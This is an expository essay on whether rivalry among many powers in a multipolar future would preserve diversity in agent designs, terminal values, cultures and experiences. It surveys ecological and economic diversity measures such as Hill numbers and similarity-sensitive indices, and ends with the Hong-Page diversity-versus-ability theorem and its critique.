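# Which Kind of Diversity a Competitive Multipolar Future Would Secure

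## Competitive futures and the four kinds of diversity

Writers on the very long-term future often sort the possibilities by who would hold power. In a *multipolar future*, no single agent or coalition holds decisive power over the rest. A *singleton* is a world order with one independent decision-making power at the highest level. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who writes in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) that such a power could fend off any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach. Bostrom thought a singleton would more likely than not form eventually. According to *Superintelligence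 17*, a post from a reading group on his later book about machine intelligence, the economist Robin Hanson is perhaps the loudest advocate of the opposite forecast.

A future is *value-locked* when its guiding values are fixed and can no longer change. This is different from being a singleton. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill borrows a definition of global value lock-in from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman: before some moment, powerful actors might still come to hold many different values; after it, they all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely ever to leave it. The definition allows for more than one actor, and MacAskill describes how several powers could become locked in together. If territory became far easier to hold than to take, whoever first settled each star system could keep it for good. Rival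 countries could also bind themselves with treaties that AI systems enforce indefinitely. A singleton, meanwhile, need not be value-locked, because even a world dictator might later give up power or reconsider what to aim for.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, Hanson suggests that values could become locked in without a ruler. In a stable universe, decentralised competition may select the values that spread best, and those then stay the most common. This complicates the case for multipolarity, since the competition that people hope will keep values changing may itself make them settle. Hanson still fears central control more. He guesses that values would converge much faster under central bodies with the power to regulate competition, but he gives no evidence about the relative speeds.

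### The coral reef

Anders Sandberg, a researcher on the long-term future, describes well what advocates of diversity want. In an interview with Laurenson (2020), *The Mega-Diverse Coral Reef Future of Humanity*, he hopes for "a Cambrian explosion of diversity", with many posthuman offshoots going their own way and interacting. He compares this future to a coral reef, with bright fish, enormous inert things, creatures the size of whales and of worms, strange symbioses, and competition. He fears that civilisation could instead get stuck in a state that is "eternally homogenous, painful, or bad". The reef also has moray eels in it. Sandberg thinks some suffering is unavoidable and the whole is still worth having, though some of his friends think people should be fixing the suffering.

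This picture mixes several kinds of diversity. The whales and worms stand for different bodies and minds. But Sandberg also wonders whether far-flung civilisations would still argue about ethics or settle on, say, 17 self-consistent ethical systems, and whether some future being might have a "Consciousness Prime" that humans lack and that makes its life worth living. When Laurenson suggests that humanity already ran the experiment by splitting into many tribes and cultures, Sandberg replies that people are not that diverse, because the same human universals turn up everywhere and have for 50,000 years. So on his view, there can be thousands of cultures with much less diversity at some deeper level.

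Sandberg includes competition in his description of the reef but never claims that rivalry between powers would produce it. Others do make the causal claim, or something near it. MacAskill lists competition between people, companies, countries and ideologies among the reasons societies change, and expects that pressure to disappear under a world government. Bostrom, though otherwise fairly sympathetic to singletons, concedes that when one state among many stagnates, others can overtake it, take in its emigrants or serve as a model for its reformers, and that a bad singleton would have no such neighbours. These are arguments about correcting mistakes. They depend on competitors being different, and do not show that competition would keep them different. Whether it would depends on how competition changes a population.

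### Selection

*Selection* is the process by which types that survive longer, or that copy themselves or gain resources faster, come to make up more of the whole. It can happen without anyone intending the result, but it needs initial variation, a way for each type to persist (by copying itself, recruiting, or keeping what it has), and unequal growth.

A small difference in growth rates can eventually leave one type of agent with nearly all resources. Suppose that two types each start with half, and that one grows by 2% a year and the other by 1%. After a century the faster type holds about 73% of the total, and after five centuries more than 99%. The slower type still exists by then, and its holdings are about 145 times what they were at the start. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) distinguishes two senses of "outcompeted". A type may lose its resources and go extinct, or it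 may survive, possibly in undiminished numbers, with an ever smaller share of the total. In the second case, the number of types does not fall even as one of them comes to own nearly everything.

The sum assumed that growth rates stay constant, and in nature they often do not. Beren Millidge built the optimistic case on this in a talk to a workshop on the world after advanced AI, published as *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026). Millidge was responding to the fear that AI systems, which can copy themselves very quickly, would compete down to bare subsistence and end up as identical maximisers of power and reproduction. Plankton already live in similar conditions. They float in water that is much the same everywhere and compete fiercely for light, yet no single species has wiped out the rest. Millidge argues that this is because extra investment in any one ability brings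 diminishing returns, a fixed energy budget forces organisms to specialise, and each new species creates openings for others. *Frequency-dependent selection*, where a type's success depends on how common it is, also helps to preserve variety. As a type spreads, others gain more from specialising in countering it, so its advantage shrinks and the population settles into a mixture.

This is a strong argument about ways of making a living. It does not by itself extend to values, as Millidge acknowledges, since plankton presumably have none. He argues separately that competition rewards cooperation, so friendship, curiosity and anger at cheats exist for good competitive reasons and could well evolve again among AIs. That may be right, but it is an argument for familiar values, which many kinds of agent would arrive at separately. If it works, it gives some reason to expect values to converge.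 Millidge also thinks that AIs might cooperate so closely that they merge into larger minds, and that the future may end in a singleton anyway.

### Wanting a thing for itself and wanting it as a means

A *terminal value* is something an agent wants for its own sake. An *instrumental value* is something it wants because it helps to get something else, as most people want money. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, shows why the difference matters under competition in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025). A utilitarian wants as much welfare in the world as possible, while a "paperclip maximiser", a stock example of a powerful agent, wants only paperclips. Both need resources first, so both fight, bargain and expand in the same way. They differ only when they decide how to use what they have gathered.

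An observer who watched them compete would therefore count one kind of agent where there are two. The observer could just as easily make the opposite error, because two agents with the same terminal value may look very different if one has found that trade serves that value best and the other has found that farming does. *Surface variety* means differences in form, label or behaviour that need not reflect different values or experiences, and a world can have a great deal of it.

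### Four things that can vary

"Diversity" in this debate can mean variety in agent designs, terminal values, cultures or experiences. To distinguish these, we can imagine a harbour run by a thousand copies of one conscious digital worker, then change one feature at a time. The copies start with the same design, want the same things, keep the same customs and have the same feelings on shift.

*Agent design* is how an agent is built and how it works, as distinct from what it wants. Suppose half of the harbour's workers were replaced by machines that had different bodies and planned differently, but shared the remaining workers' aims, customs and inner life. The harbour would then have two agent designs but would be uniform in the other three respects.

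When only *terminal values* vary, the workers again share a single design, but half ultimately want the town to flourish and half want to own the largest possible heap of pebbles. Both groups need wages first, so they load ships with equal care, by the same rules and in the same mood, and an inspector would notice no difference until someone spent their savings.

A *culture* consists of the norms, practices and beliefs that a group shares and passes on by learning. Suppose the night shift teaches its recruits to count in dozens and settle quarrels by drawing lots, while the day shift teaches its recruits to count in tens and settle quarrels by majority vote. The workers still have the same build and ultimate wants, and a day's work feels the same to all of them.

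Variety of *experiences* means variety of experience types, or qualitative kinds of conscious experience, such as awe or the taste of salt. If half of the original workers moved to the breakwater, where they tasted spray all day, and the other half moved to a windowless office with music playing, the harbour would contain new sensations even if nobody's design, aims or customs changed.

The example is stipulated, and the four kinds of diversity are harder to separate in real cases. A mind with a different design would probably have different experiences, and Sandberg's "Consciousness Prime" might well require a new design. Culture and terminal values overlap too. On Millidge's account, people learn abstract values such as duty and honour from their society, so a value may spread as part of a culture and become something a person wants for its own sake. Still, if the four kinds can vary separately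 at all, evidence that competition preserves one of them is not yet evidence about the others.

### The number of powers

The number of independent powers is separate from all four kinds of diversity. A thousand sovereign powers could all want the same thing, and Bostrom says explicitly that a singleton need not be monolithic. It could contain an enormous variety of agents pursuing different goals, as a liberal democracy does, and a superintelligent machine in charge of one might even cultivate diversity inside it if that served its purposes.

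Bostrom's own usage blurs this second case. If all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures came to accept fundamentally the same values, he would count them as a singleton. Under that usage, a multipolar future has diverse values more or less by definition. To find out whether rivalry keeps values diverse, we should count powers by whether they decide independently, and treat what they want as a separate question.

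American radio suggests that the variety of what competitors offer cannot be inferred from their number. In 1996 the Telecommunications Act relaxed the limits on local station ownership, and a wave of mergers followed. Berry and Waldfogel, in *Mergers, Station Entry, and Programming Variety in Radio Broadcasting*, compared 243 radio markets in 1993 and 1997. Over those years the average Herfindahl index in major media markets, a standard measure of ownership concentration, rose by almost 65 percent. They found that concentration reduced the entry of stations and increased the variety of programmes. The journal version, *Do Mergers Increase Product Variety?* (2001), is slightly more cautious, reporting that the number of formats rose relative to the number of stations, with some evidence of an absolute increase. Sweeting (2010), in *The Effects of Mergers on Product Positioning*, found instead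 that variety in music radio did not increase overall. Firms that bought a competing station tended to set it apart from the one they already had, but the merged stations also became more like those of other competitors. Radio formats are very different from civilisations, so the case shows only that the number of competitors and the amount of variety can move separately.

Having many powers also does not guarantee that any of them gets the world it wants. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen, and gives the rise of agriculture as a past example of such a change.

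### Two questions about a multipolar future

Selection acts on whatever affects survival and growth, and there is no reason to expect the four kinds of diversity to matter equally for that. Selection might keep the kinds that are easy to see, such as designs and customs, while removing variety in the terminal values and experiences that bear on how good the future is. Carlsmith describes a world under constant selection for *power-maximising values*, terminal values that favour growth, power and resource use for their own sake. He calls agents that hold them "locusts", though he regrets the word by the end of the talk. Such a world might converge on one hyper-optimised strategy, or it might resemble an ecosystem in which strategies keep changing. Carlsmith does not claim to know which. In the ecosystem version, agents could differ as much as Sandberg's whales and worms, yet all might want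 the same thing. Experience could disappear as well, since Bostrom can imagine a society full of intricate and intelligent structures in which nobody is conscious.

The other question is which kind of diversity defenders of multipolarity need, and the answer depends on why they defend it. Someone who wants rival states as insurance against a bad regime needs societies with different institutions to flee to or copy, but could accept everyone having the same terminal values. Someone who hopes moral argument will stay open has a much greater need for people who disagree about what is worth wanting. And if the reef appeals because it promises kinds of consciousness that nobody has yet had, varied governments or machines will not provide them unless they bring new experiences.

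## How diversity is measured

To find out whether competition preserves some kind of diversity, we need a way to tell when a population has less of it. Counting types is not enough, because the count doesn't change when one type comes to own nearly everything, and it doesn't reflect how different the types are from each other. Ecologists face both problems when they compare forests, and many of the better measures come from their field.

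### Variety, balance and disparity

*A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society* (Stirling 2007) compares how ecologists, economists, energy planners and others use the word "diversity", and concludes that they all mean some combination of three properties. *Variety* is the number of types. *Balance* is how evenly the population divides among them. *Disparity* is how different the types are from one another. If one of these rises while the other two stay fixed, diversity rises.

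No single property is enough to measure diversity. Twenty species of beetle make a less diverse community than a somewhat smaller number of species that includes insects, reptiles and mammals. An electricity supply that gets 90% of its power from one of three very different sources may be less diverse than one that draws equally on three more similar sources. Disparity also affects how variety and balance are measured, because nobody can count types without first deciding which differences make a separate type. Stirling's example is renewable energy, which can be counted as one entry in a national energy mix or as separate entries for wind, solar, tidal and so on.

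Stirling combines the three properties in one sum over all pairs of different types:

Σ d_ij p_i p_j

Here p_i and p_j are the shares of the two types, and d_ij is the difference between them. Stirling doubts that there is a single right way to weigh the three properties in an index, and offers the sum as a way to test how much an answer depends on the weights. Baum and Owe (2024) start from the same three properties in *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, which asks whether diversity is good in itself. They also discuss a less familiar view that balance can reduce diversity, because types that are all equally common don't vary in how common they are.

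### Effective numbers

Scores on Stirling's sum are hard to interpret. Ten equally common and completely different types score 0.45, and five such types score 0.40, so losing half the types lowers the score by only a ninth. In *Entropy and diversity*, Jost makes a similar complaint about the standard indices in ecology and recommends converting them all into effective numbers. The *effective number of types* is the number of equally common types that would give the same diversity score as the actual mixture. Ten equally common types have an effective number of 10, which falls to 5 if half of them disappear.

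The ecologist Mark Hill introduced the usual family of effective numbers in 1973, as Leinster (2020) explains in *Entropy and Diversity*. If p_i is the share of the population that belongs to type i, the *Hill number* of order q is

(Σ p_i^q)^(1/(1−q))

Suppose a world contains 100 agents, ten of each of ten designs. They also have four value systems, but 97 agents hold the same one and the other three each hold a different one. When q is 2, we square each share, add up the squares and take the reciprocal to get the effective number. For the designs, ten squares of 0.01 add up to 0.1, so the effective number is 10. For the value systems, one square of 0.9409 and three of 0.0001 add up to 0.9412, so the effective number is about 1.06.

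The number at q = 2 is the average number of random pairs of agents we must draw to get two of the same type, if a pair can contain the same agent twice. We would need ten pairs on average to find a match in design, but the first pair would nearly always match in values.

The parameter q determines how much rare types count. At q = 0, every type that is present contributes 1 to the sum, so the Hill number is the number of types. As q rises, the terms for rare types shrink much faster than those for common types. When q is infinite, the Hill number is 1 divided by the share of the most common type. The formula is undefined at q = 1, where it would require dividing by zero, but its limit there is the exponential of Shannon entropy, which measures how uncertain we would be about the type of an agent drawn at random.

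| Population of 100 agents | q = 0 | q = 1 | q = 2 | q = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten designs, ten agents each | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Four value systems, with 97, 1, 1 and 1 agents | 4 | 1.18 | 1.06 | 1.03 |
| Two value systems, with 50 agents each | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The last two rows show that the choice of q can reverse a comparison. The world with four value systems is more diverse than the evenly divided one if q is below about 0.36, and less diverse if q is higher. Such reversals are common in real data. Leinster cites a survey of marine life at 16 sites on the Norwegian continental shelf, in which q determines which site is more diverse in at least 53 of the 120 pairs. He regards q as a choice of viewpoint, with no right value, and recommends plotting the result for every q so that nobody can pick the one that suits their case. For the great apes, the plot starts at 8, the number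 of species, and drops almost at once to just above 1, because more than 99.9% of individual apes are human.

Economists use the same mathematics. The Herfindahl index, which Berry and Waldfogel used to track radio station ownership, is the sum of squared market shares, so it is the reciprocal of the Hill number at q = 2. If the index rises by 65%, the effective number of owners falls by about 39%.

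In their handbook chapter *Diversity*, Nehring and Puppe object that nobody has explained what q stands for. It might describe something in the world or only the taste of the person measuring, and they see no good grounds for preferring one value of q to another. They suggest using a sample size instead. Diversity is then the number of types a visitor should expect to find in a given number of random meetings, possibly including repeat meetings with the same agent. In the world where 97 of 100 agents agree, ten meetings would turn up about 1.3 value systems on average, and a hundred would turn up about 2.9. Rare types matter more as the sample grows. Nehring and Puppe add that the sample could also represent the individuals who survive some future process of evolution, which makes this measure useful for thinking about selection.

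### When types resemble each other

Hill numbers rest on the assumption that different types have nothing in common. Leinster and Cobbold, in *Measuring diversity*, remove it with a second formula:

(Σ p_i (Zp)_i^(q−1))^(1/(1−q))

The table Z gives the similarity of every pair of types, from 0 for types with nothing in common to 1 for identical types. The new term, (Zp)_i, is the average similarity between a member of type i and a randomly chosen member of the population. Leinster and Cobbold call this the type's *ordinariness*. A rare type can be very ordinary if many other agents are similar to it. When no two types have anything in common, ordinariness equals the type's share of the population, and the formula reduces to the Hill number.

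Now suppose that the ten designs are all 90% similar to one another. Any agent has a 10% chance of sharing a design with a randomly chosen agent, which counts as a similarity of 1, and a 90% chance of having a different design, which counts as 0.9. The ordinariness of every design is therefore 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91. Because all ten designs are equally ordinary, the effective number falls from 10 to 1/0.91, or about 1.1, at every q.

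Adding more designs of this sort would barely raise the effective number. A thousand equally common designs, each 90% similar to every other, would have an effective number of only 1.11. If the original ten were 50% similar to one another, their effective number would be 1.8, so similarity affects the result far more than the number of designs does.

Because the meaning of "90% similar" is not obvious, Leinster suggests checking such a figure by asking how many types an even mixture of two types would amount to. If the answer is d, their similarity is 2/d − 1. A similarity of 90% implies that two designs together amount to about 1.05 designs. Someone who thinks they amount to 1.5 should use a similarity of one third instead, which gives the ten designs an effective number of 2.5.

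Accounting for similarity can also change which of two populations is measured as more diverse. Leinster and Cobbold used counts of butterflies from one subfamily in the canopy and understorey of an Ecuadorian rainforest. When they assumed that different species had nothing in common, the canopy was at least as diverse as the understorey at every q. When they gave species of the same genus a similarity of 0.5, the understorey was more diverse for all q above about 1, because most of the canopy butterflies belonged to a single genus. They admit that they chose 0.5 arbitrarily.

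Leinster and Cobbold accept that diversity is subjective, because the answer depends on which characteristics someone cares about. Strains of the parasite *Plasmodium* look nearly identical when we compare whole genomes, but much more varied when we compare only the part that determines their antigens, the molecules that an immune system recognises. Even a plain Hill number involves a choice of similarity, since it assumes that different types have zero similarity. The diversity of agents also depends on which characteristics we compare, so each of the four kinds of diversity needs its own table of similarities.

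### Distances and attributes

The economist Martin Weitzman's *On Diversity* (1992) measures diversity using only the distances between types. The simplest version starts with one type and adds the others one at a time. Each new type adds its distance from the nearest type already in the set. If the first of our ten designs is worth 1 and every pair is 0.1 apart, the set is worth 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. A thousand such designs would be worth 100.9, compared with 1.11 under Leinster and Cobbold's formula. Many small differences can therefore add up to a lot of diversity under Weitzman's measure but not under Leinster and Cobbold's.

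In the simple version of Weitzman's method, the result can depend on the order in which we add the types. Suppose that three types lie on a line, one step apart. If we add them from left to right, the second and third contribute one step each, for a total of two. If we add the two ends first and then the middle, they contribute two steps and one step, for a total of three. Weitzman found that the order makes no difference only if, among any three types, the two largest distances are equal. Distances on an evolutionary tree meet this condition, but many others do not. A more general version of the method does not require this condition, but Nehring and Puppe criticise it because it allows a type to add more diversity to a large set than to a smaller set contained in it.

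*A Theory of Diversity* (Nehring and Puppe 2002) proposes measuring a set's diversity by adding up the weights of its attributes, counting each attribute once if at least one member has it. A whale and a rhinoceros are both mammals, so their combined value is the sum of their separate values minus the weight of "being a mammal". In this example a whale and a shark share no attributes, so their combined value is the full sum. If living in the ocean also matters, whales share one attribute with rhinos and another with sharks, and the attributes no longer form a tree. Nehring and Puppe proved that Weitzman's simple method works exactly when the relevant attributes form a tree.

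Measures based on attributes can also detect a loss that measures based only on distances miss. In an example adapted from Nehring and Puppe, four agents answer four yes-or-no moral questions. Three of them answer no-no-no-no, no-no-yes-yes and yes-no-yes-no. The fourth could answer no-yes-yes-no or yes-no-no-yes. Either way, every pair of agents disagrees on exactly two questions, so a measure that uses only the distances between pairs gives the same result. But if the fourth agent answers yes-no-no-yes, nobody answers yes to the second question. This matters for anyone who wants moral debate to stay open, because one position can disappear entirely while the average level of disagreement stays the same. The drawback of using attributes is that someone has to choose many weights, since ten types can share attributes in 1,023 different combinations, although there are ways to rule most of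 these out in advance.

Neither Weitzman's measure nor the basic attribute measure includes the share of each type. Nehring and Puppe call this an *absolute* conception of diversity, in which adding something to a set can never make it less diverse. In a *relative* conception, such as the one behind Hill numbers, adding more and more copies of one type makes the population less diverse. The choice matters for Bostrom's second sense of "outcompeted", in which a type survives but its share keeps shrinking. The decline doesn't reduce absolute diversity until the type dies out, but it reduces relative diversity long before then.

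### Choices that decide the answer

Even with a fixed formula, the result depends on how finely we divide the types. Leinster and Cobbold give an example with three species whose shares are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. If biologists split the largest into two equal species, the Hill number with q infinite doubles from 1.67 to 3.33, although no animal has changed. If the two new species are 90% similar, the similarity-sensitive figure rises only to about 1.75.

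The effect can be much larger with values. The 97 agents who agree surely differ in some details, and if we count each of them as a separate type, the effective number of value systems rises from 1.06 to 100. If we also treat their 97 versions as 99% similar to one another, the effective number is only 1.07 at q = 2. Including similarity therefore makes the result depend much less on where we draw lines between types, but the difficulty is then in choosing the similarities.

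The result also depends on what the shares measure. Nehring and Puppe note that a biologist may weight species by their total mass, while social measures usually count individuals. For agents, the obvious candidates are headcount and resources, which can give opposite answers. Suppose that each of the three dissenters in the world of 100 agents owns a quarter of everything, and the other 97 agents share the remaining quarter. At q = 2, the effective number of value systems is still 1.06 by headcount, but it is 4 by resources.

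Diversity can also be higher by headcount than by resources. If the two types in the earlier example, with growth rates of 2% and 1%, always have equal numbers of members, their effective number after five centuries is still 2 by headcount, but only about 1.01 by resources at q = 2. Resources are the better weight for predicting what agents will build, because building takes resources. Headcount seems more appropriate for measuring the variety of lives that agents lead.

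Finally, the same total can come from differences within groups, between them, or both. Suppose the 100 agents live in ten countries of ten, and the ten designs are again equally common and completely different. If every country has one agent of each design, the effective number within each country is 10, and there is one kind of country. If each country has ten agents of a single design, the effective number within each is 1, and there are ten kinds of country. If the countries form five pairs, where each pair has two designs of its own and each country has five agents of each, the effective number within each country is 2, and there are five kinds of country. In all three cases, multiplying the effective number within countries by the number of kinds of country gives the world total of 10.

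Diversity is harder to split into within-group and between-group parts when groups differ in size and overlap only partly, as real groups do. According to *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (2019), the Hill number at q = 1 is the only measure that meets the usual requirements and still keeps the two parts independent. *How to partition diversity* (2014) extends the approach to types that resemble each other by measuring each group's diversity relative to the whole population.

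This distinction is especially important for a multipolar future. If ten powers each start with a different design and then exchange members until they all have the same mixture, diversity within each power rises from 1 to 10. The differences between the powers disappear, and the world's total diversity stays the same.

### What each kind of diversity would need

To apply these formulas to designs, values, cultures or experiences, we would normally need a list of types, a distance between them, and an observable way to identify each agent's type. We would also need to know how common each type is, which *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023), a paper on diversity measures for science and machine learning, counts among the strong assumptions behind Hill numbers. We can sometimes do without the list. Leinster and Cobbold show that if we can measure the similarity of any two individuals, we can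 estimate the diversity at q = 2 by sampling random pairs, averaging their similarities and taking the reciprocal. This helps with microbes, which biologists often cannot sort into species, and it could help with agents that are hard to categorize. But it still requires a distance and something to observe.

Diversity of agent design is the easiest kind of diversity to measure, because an engineer with access to the agents could list their components and compare them directly. Someone without access would have to rely on behaviour, for instance by measuring how differently the agents answer a survey, and that would not separate differences in design from differences in goals.

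To measure the diversity of terminal values, the list of attributes would have to leave out everything that agents want only as a means. *Preference Diversity* (Ammann and Puppe, 2024) adapts the attribute approach to groups of decision makers, each identified by their preferences, so the mathematics for comparing groups exists. Observing terminal values is harder, since a preference inferred from agents' choices may be purely instrumental.

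Researchers can observe much about a culture, because people can report their norms and others can watch whether they follow them. Differences in survey answers can be used to calculate a distance between populations. But researchers have no agreed list of cultures, since a culture can be a nation, a language community or a single profession. Where they draw the boundaries determines which differences count as within a culture and which as between cultures.

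Diversity of experiences is the hardest to measure. There is no accepted list of experience types. The distance between two experiences might be based on how alike they feel, but that judgement comes from the subjects themselves. An outside observer has only the subjects' reports, their behaviour and the workings of their brains or machinery. For an unfamiliar kind of agent, this evidence may not be enough to establish whether it has experiences at all.

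## Diversity of agent designs

Agents can differ in design, for example in their problem-solving methods. A harbour might have two programs for scheduling its cranes, one that tries thousands of possible timetables and keeps the best, and another that looks for similar days in the past and adapts what worked then. The programs could also differ in architecture (which parts they have and how the parts connect), in size, or in how far they divide the work among separate modules.

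We can compare two programs by their structure, by how recently they had a common predecessor, or by what they can do. These comparisons can give very different answers about how similar the programs are, and biologists have studied such disagreements in detail.

### Many forms, one function

Some strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli* share less than 40% of their protein-coding genes, even though they are closely related. Conversely, most of the ways microbes get energy occur on many separate branches of their family tree, partly because unrelated microbes can exchange genes. Ecologists use the term *functional redundancy* when several species in one place can perform the same function. For example, groundwater can contain hundreds of kinds of microbe that can oxidise hydrogen.

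One survey covered the microbes living in the leaf "tanks" of 22 bromeliads in a Brazilian national park. The mix of species varied greatly from plant to plant, but the proportions of genes for functions such as fermentation and oxygen respiration hardly changed.

Designs with different structures can also function the same way. *Many-to-One Mapping of Form to Function* (Wainwright, Alfaro et al., 2005) shows this in the jaws of labrid fish, where a loop of four rigid bars carries motion from the lower jaw to the upper. Loops of many different shapes turn the upper jaw by the same amount for each degree that the lower jaw turns. In simulations of jaws evolving on family trees of 500 species, diversity of shape accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in mechanical diversity (R² = 0.25). According to Wainwright (2007), any property that depends on three or more parts has this *many-to-one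 mapping*. Most agents have far more than three parts, so we should expect it to be common among them too.

A comparison by function also depends on which functions we test. Several labrid species have the same ratio of upper-jaw to lower-jaw rotation but differ in another mechanical property of the same four-bar linkage. Microbes that perform the same chemical reaction may differ in how they attach to surfaces or in which viruses can kill them. If we test agents on only one task, we may call them redundant even though they would respond very differently to a change in their surroundings.

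### What keeps designs different

Millidge's plankton coexist partly because they specialise. Ecological theory gives a rough limit on how many competitors can coexist this way. In a well-mixed environment at equilibrium, each scarce resource can limit at most one surviving population. The population that can maintain itself on the smallest supply uses the resource until too little remains for its rivals, and they shrink. If electricity is the only thing in short supply, the design that needs the least of it should eventually displace the others. If memory chips are also scarce, a second design can survive by needing fewer of them.

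Separate niches preserve variety only if no design is best in all of them. Trade-offs can prevent one design from winning everywhere. For example, a microbe that takes up nutrients faster may be less resistant to viruses.

The advantage of being rare, which Millidge also cites, can protect a weaker design up to a point. Suppose that design A earns 2 points a year more than design B, but attackers concentrate on whatever is common, so each design loses 10 points multiplied by its share of the population. When A makes up 60% of the population, it loses 6 points and B loses 4, which cancels A's lead. Above 60%, B does better and recovers, so the population settles at 60% A and 40% B. But if A's lead were more than 10 points, A would take over despite the attacks. Biologists have proposed that viruses repeatedly cut down dominant microbes in this way, although experimental evidence is still rare.

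Division of labour is another source of variety. In *Paradox of Diversity in the Collective Brain*, Schimmelpfennig, Razek and colleagues model a group whose members each have a fixed capacity b for learning and face M fields of knowledge. A specialist reaches skill b in one field, while someone who studies everything reaches only b/M in each. But specialists have less in common and find it harder to coordinate. Larger groups can support narrower specialists. A small town may have one general physician, while a doctor in New York can specialize in one part of the renal system.

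Their model concerns what people learn, and agents can learn different skills without differing in design. A thousand copies of one program could learn a thousand trades. Division of labour produces different designs only when building an agent for a particular job works better than training a general one to do it, or when agents start buying from others the functions they used to perform themselves, as in one of Bostrom's scenarios.

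### What makes designs converge

Common standards give the advantage to common designs instead of rare ones. Suppose the same two designs no longer face attackers but depend on spare parts and trained mechanics, which are easier to find for a common design. Each design now gains 10 points multiplied by its share of the population. Design A still has its 2-point lead, but it takes over the whole population only if it starts with more than 40% of it. If it starts below 40%, it disappears and the worse design takes over.

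A standard can help variety if it covers only the connections between machines and leaves their internal design open. For example, when every crane can lift the same containers, a harbour can buy cranes from several makers without rebuilding its quays.

Designs may also converge because few of them perform extremely well. In *E. coli* and fish jaws, many forms can achieve an ordinary result, but *Ubiquity of many-to-one mapping in functional traits*, which used computer simulations to count the possible forms, reports far fewer solutions at extreme values than at moderate ones. For example, if a machine has three parts, each with a setting from 1 to 6, and its performance is the total of those settings, there are 27 ways to reach 10, three ways to reach 17, and only one way to reach 18. Many designs remain possible if competitors can survive with a performance of 10, but only one does if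 nothing short of the best performance survives.

Designs that start far apart may stay different even under strong selection for the same performance. Wainwright and colleagues applied the same selection to three different starting jaws in a genetic model. The jaws came to work alike, but their shapes converged only when the starting shapes were similar, because each lineage had to improve the jaw it already had.

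Easy copying removes that obstacle. The owner of an inferior software agent can replace it with a copy of the leader's instead of improving it step by step. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues expect very faithful transmission and very close connections to reduce diversity in human societies for similar reasons. Losing diversity may hurt the group later. In the simulations in *Better than best* (Wu 2024), groups whose members always copied the best solution they knew of could do worse than groups whose members copied a random one that was better than their own. But a competitor under immediate pressure has an obvious reason to copy the best, so rivalry may reduce diversity that would have helped everyone.

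Competition is likely to preserve a variety of designs where many different resources are scarce and successful designs are hard to copy. It is much less likely to do so where one ability decides the outcome and anyone can download the winning design.

### Failing separately

One reason to want different designs is that they may not all fail together. Suppose every design has a 1% chance each year of a fault that disables all its copies. A harbour with ten machines of one design has a 1% chance of losing all of them. With ten designs that fail independently, the chance of losing all ten machines is 1 in 10²⁰, so the harbour would almost never have to close. The expected number of machines lost is the same in both cases, but the chance of losing at least one rises from 1% to about 9.6%.

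This calculation depends heavily on the designs failing independently. If all ten share a component that has a 0.1% chance of disabling every machine containing it, the risk of total loss is at least 0.1%. Ancestry is useful evidence of independence because designs with a recent common ancestor may have inherited the same flaw. Function is a poor guide, since a good backup does the same job as the machine it replaces. In bioreactors, tanks in which microbes treat waste or produce methane, output often stays steady while the species change a great deal. A measure based only on what the microbes produce would assign no value to the variety that may be keeping production going.

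### Searching together

Agents with different designs might also solve problems together that none could solve alone. In *Making the Difference*, the economist Scott Page distinguishes this benefit of combining different tools from the benefit of spreading risk. Hong and Page (2004) made the best-known argument for combining tools in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*.

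They describe a problem solver by its *perspective*, the way it represents possible solutions, and its *heuristic*, the rule it uses to search among them. Two agents that differ in both can still act identically, so the mapping from design to behavior is many-to-one here as well. In the main simulation, all agents have the same perspective and search a circle of 2,000 positions, each with a random value between 0 and 100. An agent's heuristic is an ordered list of three different step lengths, each between 1 and 12, so there are 1,320 possible heuristics. An agent with the list 1, 4, 11 looks one position ahead and moves there if the value is higher, then tries four ahead, then eleven, and repeats the cycle until no step improves the value.

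The agents in a team search in turn. When one gets stuck, the next continues from that position, and the search ends when no agent can improve on it. Teams of the ten agents with the best individual scores averaged 92.56 over 50 trials, while teams of ten randomly chosen agents averaged 94.53. The best agents tended to have similar heuristics, so they got stuck in the same places. With teams of twenty, the gap fell from about 2 points to about 1, because the top twenty were more varied than the top ten.

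Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which they offer as an explanation of the simulation. It assumes a finite set of solutions and the following:

- All agents rate solutions by the same value function, which has a single best solution.
- No agent ever moves to a worse solution, and using the same agent twice in a row achieves nothing more than using it once.
- Every agent fails to find the best solution from at least one starting point.
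- At every solution except the best, at least one agent would move somewhere else.
- One agent has a higher average score than all the others.
- A team gets stuck only where every member is stuck.

Under these conditions, with probability one, there are numbers N₁ and N such that N₁ agents drawn at random outperform the best N₁ from a separate random draw of N agents. The proof has two steps. A large enough random team will include agents that can get past every obstacle, so it always finds the best solution. If N is large enough, the best N₁ agents are all copies of the single best agent, which sometimes fails to find that solution.

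### The dispute over the theorem

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson gave a counterexample to the theorem. Suppose there are four solutions, worth 1, 2, 2 and 3. One agent moves the team from one solution worth 2 to the other, and another agent moves it back. Some agent can always move the team, as the theorem requires, but the team never reaches the solution worth 3. The theorem holds if we also assume that no two solutions have the same value.

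Thompson's larger objection was that the repaired theorem is trivial, because it compares a group that must succeed, given the assumptions, with an agent that must sometimes fail. To show how much the result depends on copies, she imagined choosing among six agents by throwing a die. Fifty throws will almost certainly include all six. In 10,000 throws, the best agent will almost certainly come up at least fifty times, so the "best fifty" are fifty copies of it, which do no better than one because they cannot divide the work. An employer choosing among real applicants is not choosing among copies. Hong and Page had already acknowledged that the identical copies are an artefact of the finite version, and said that in a more general version the best agents become similar but need not be identical.

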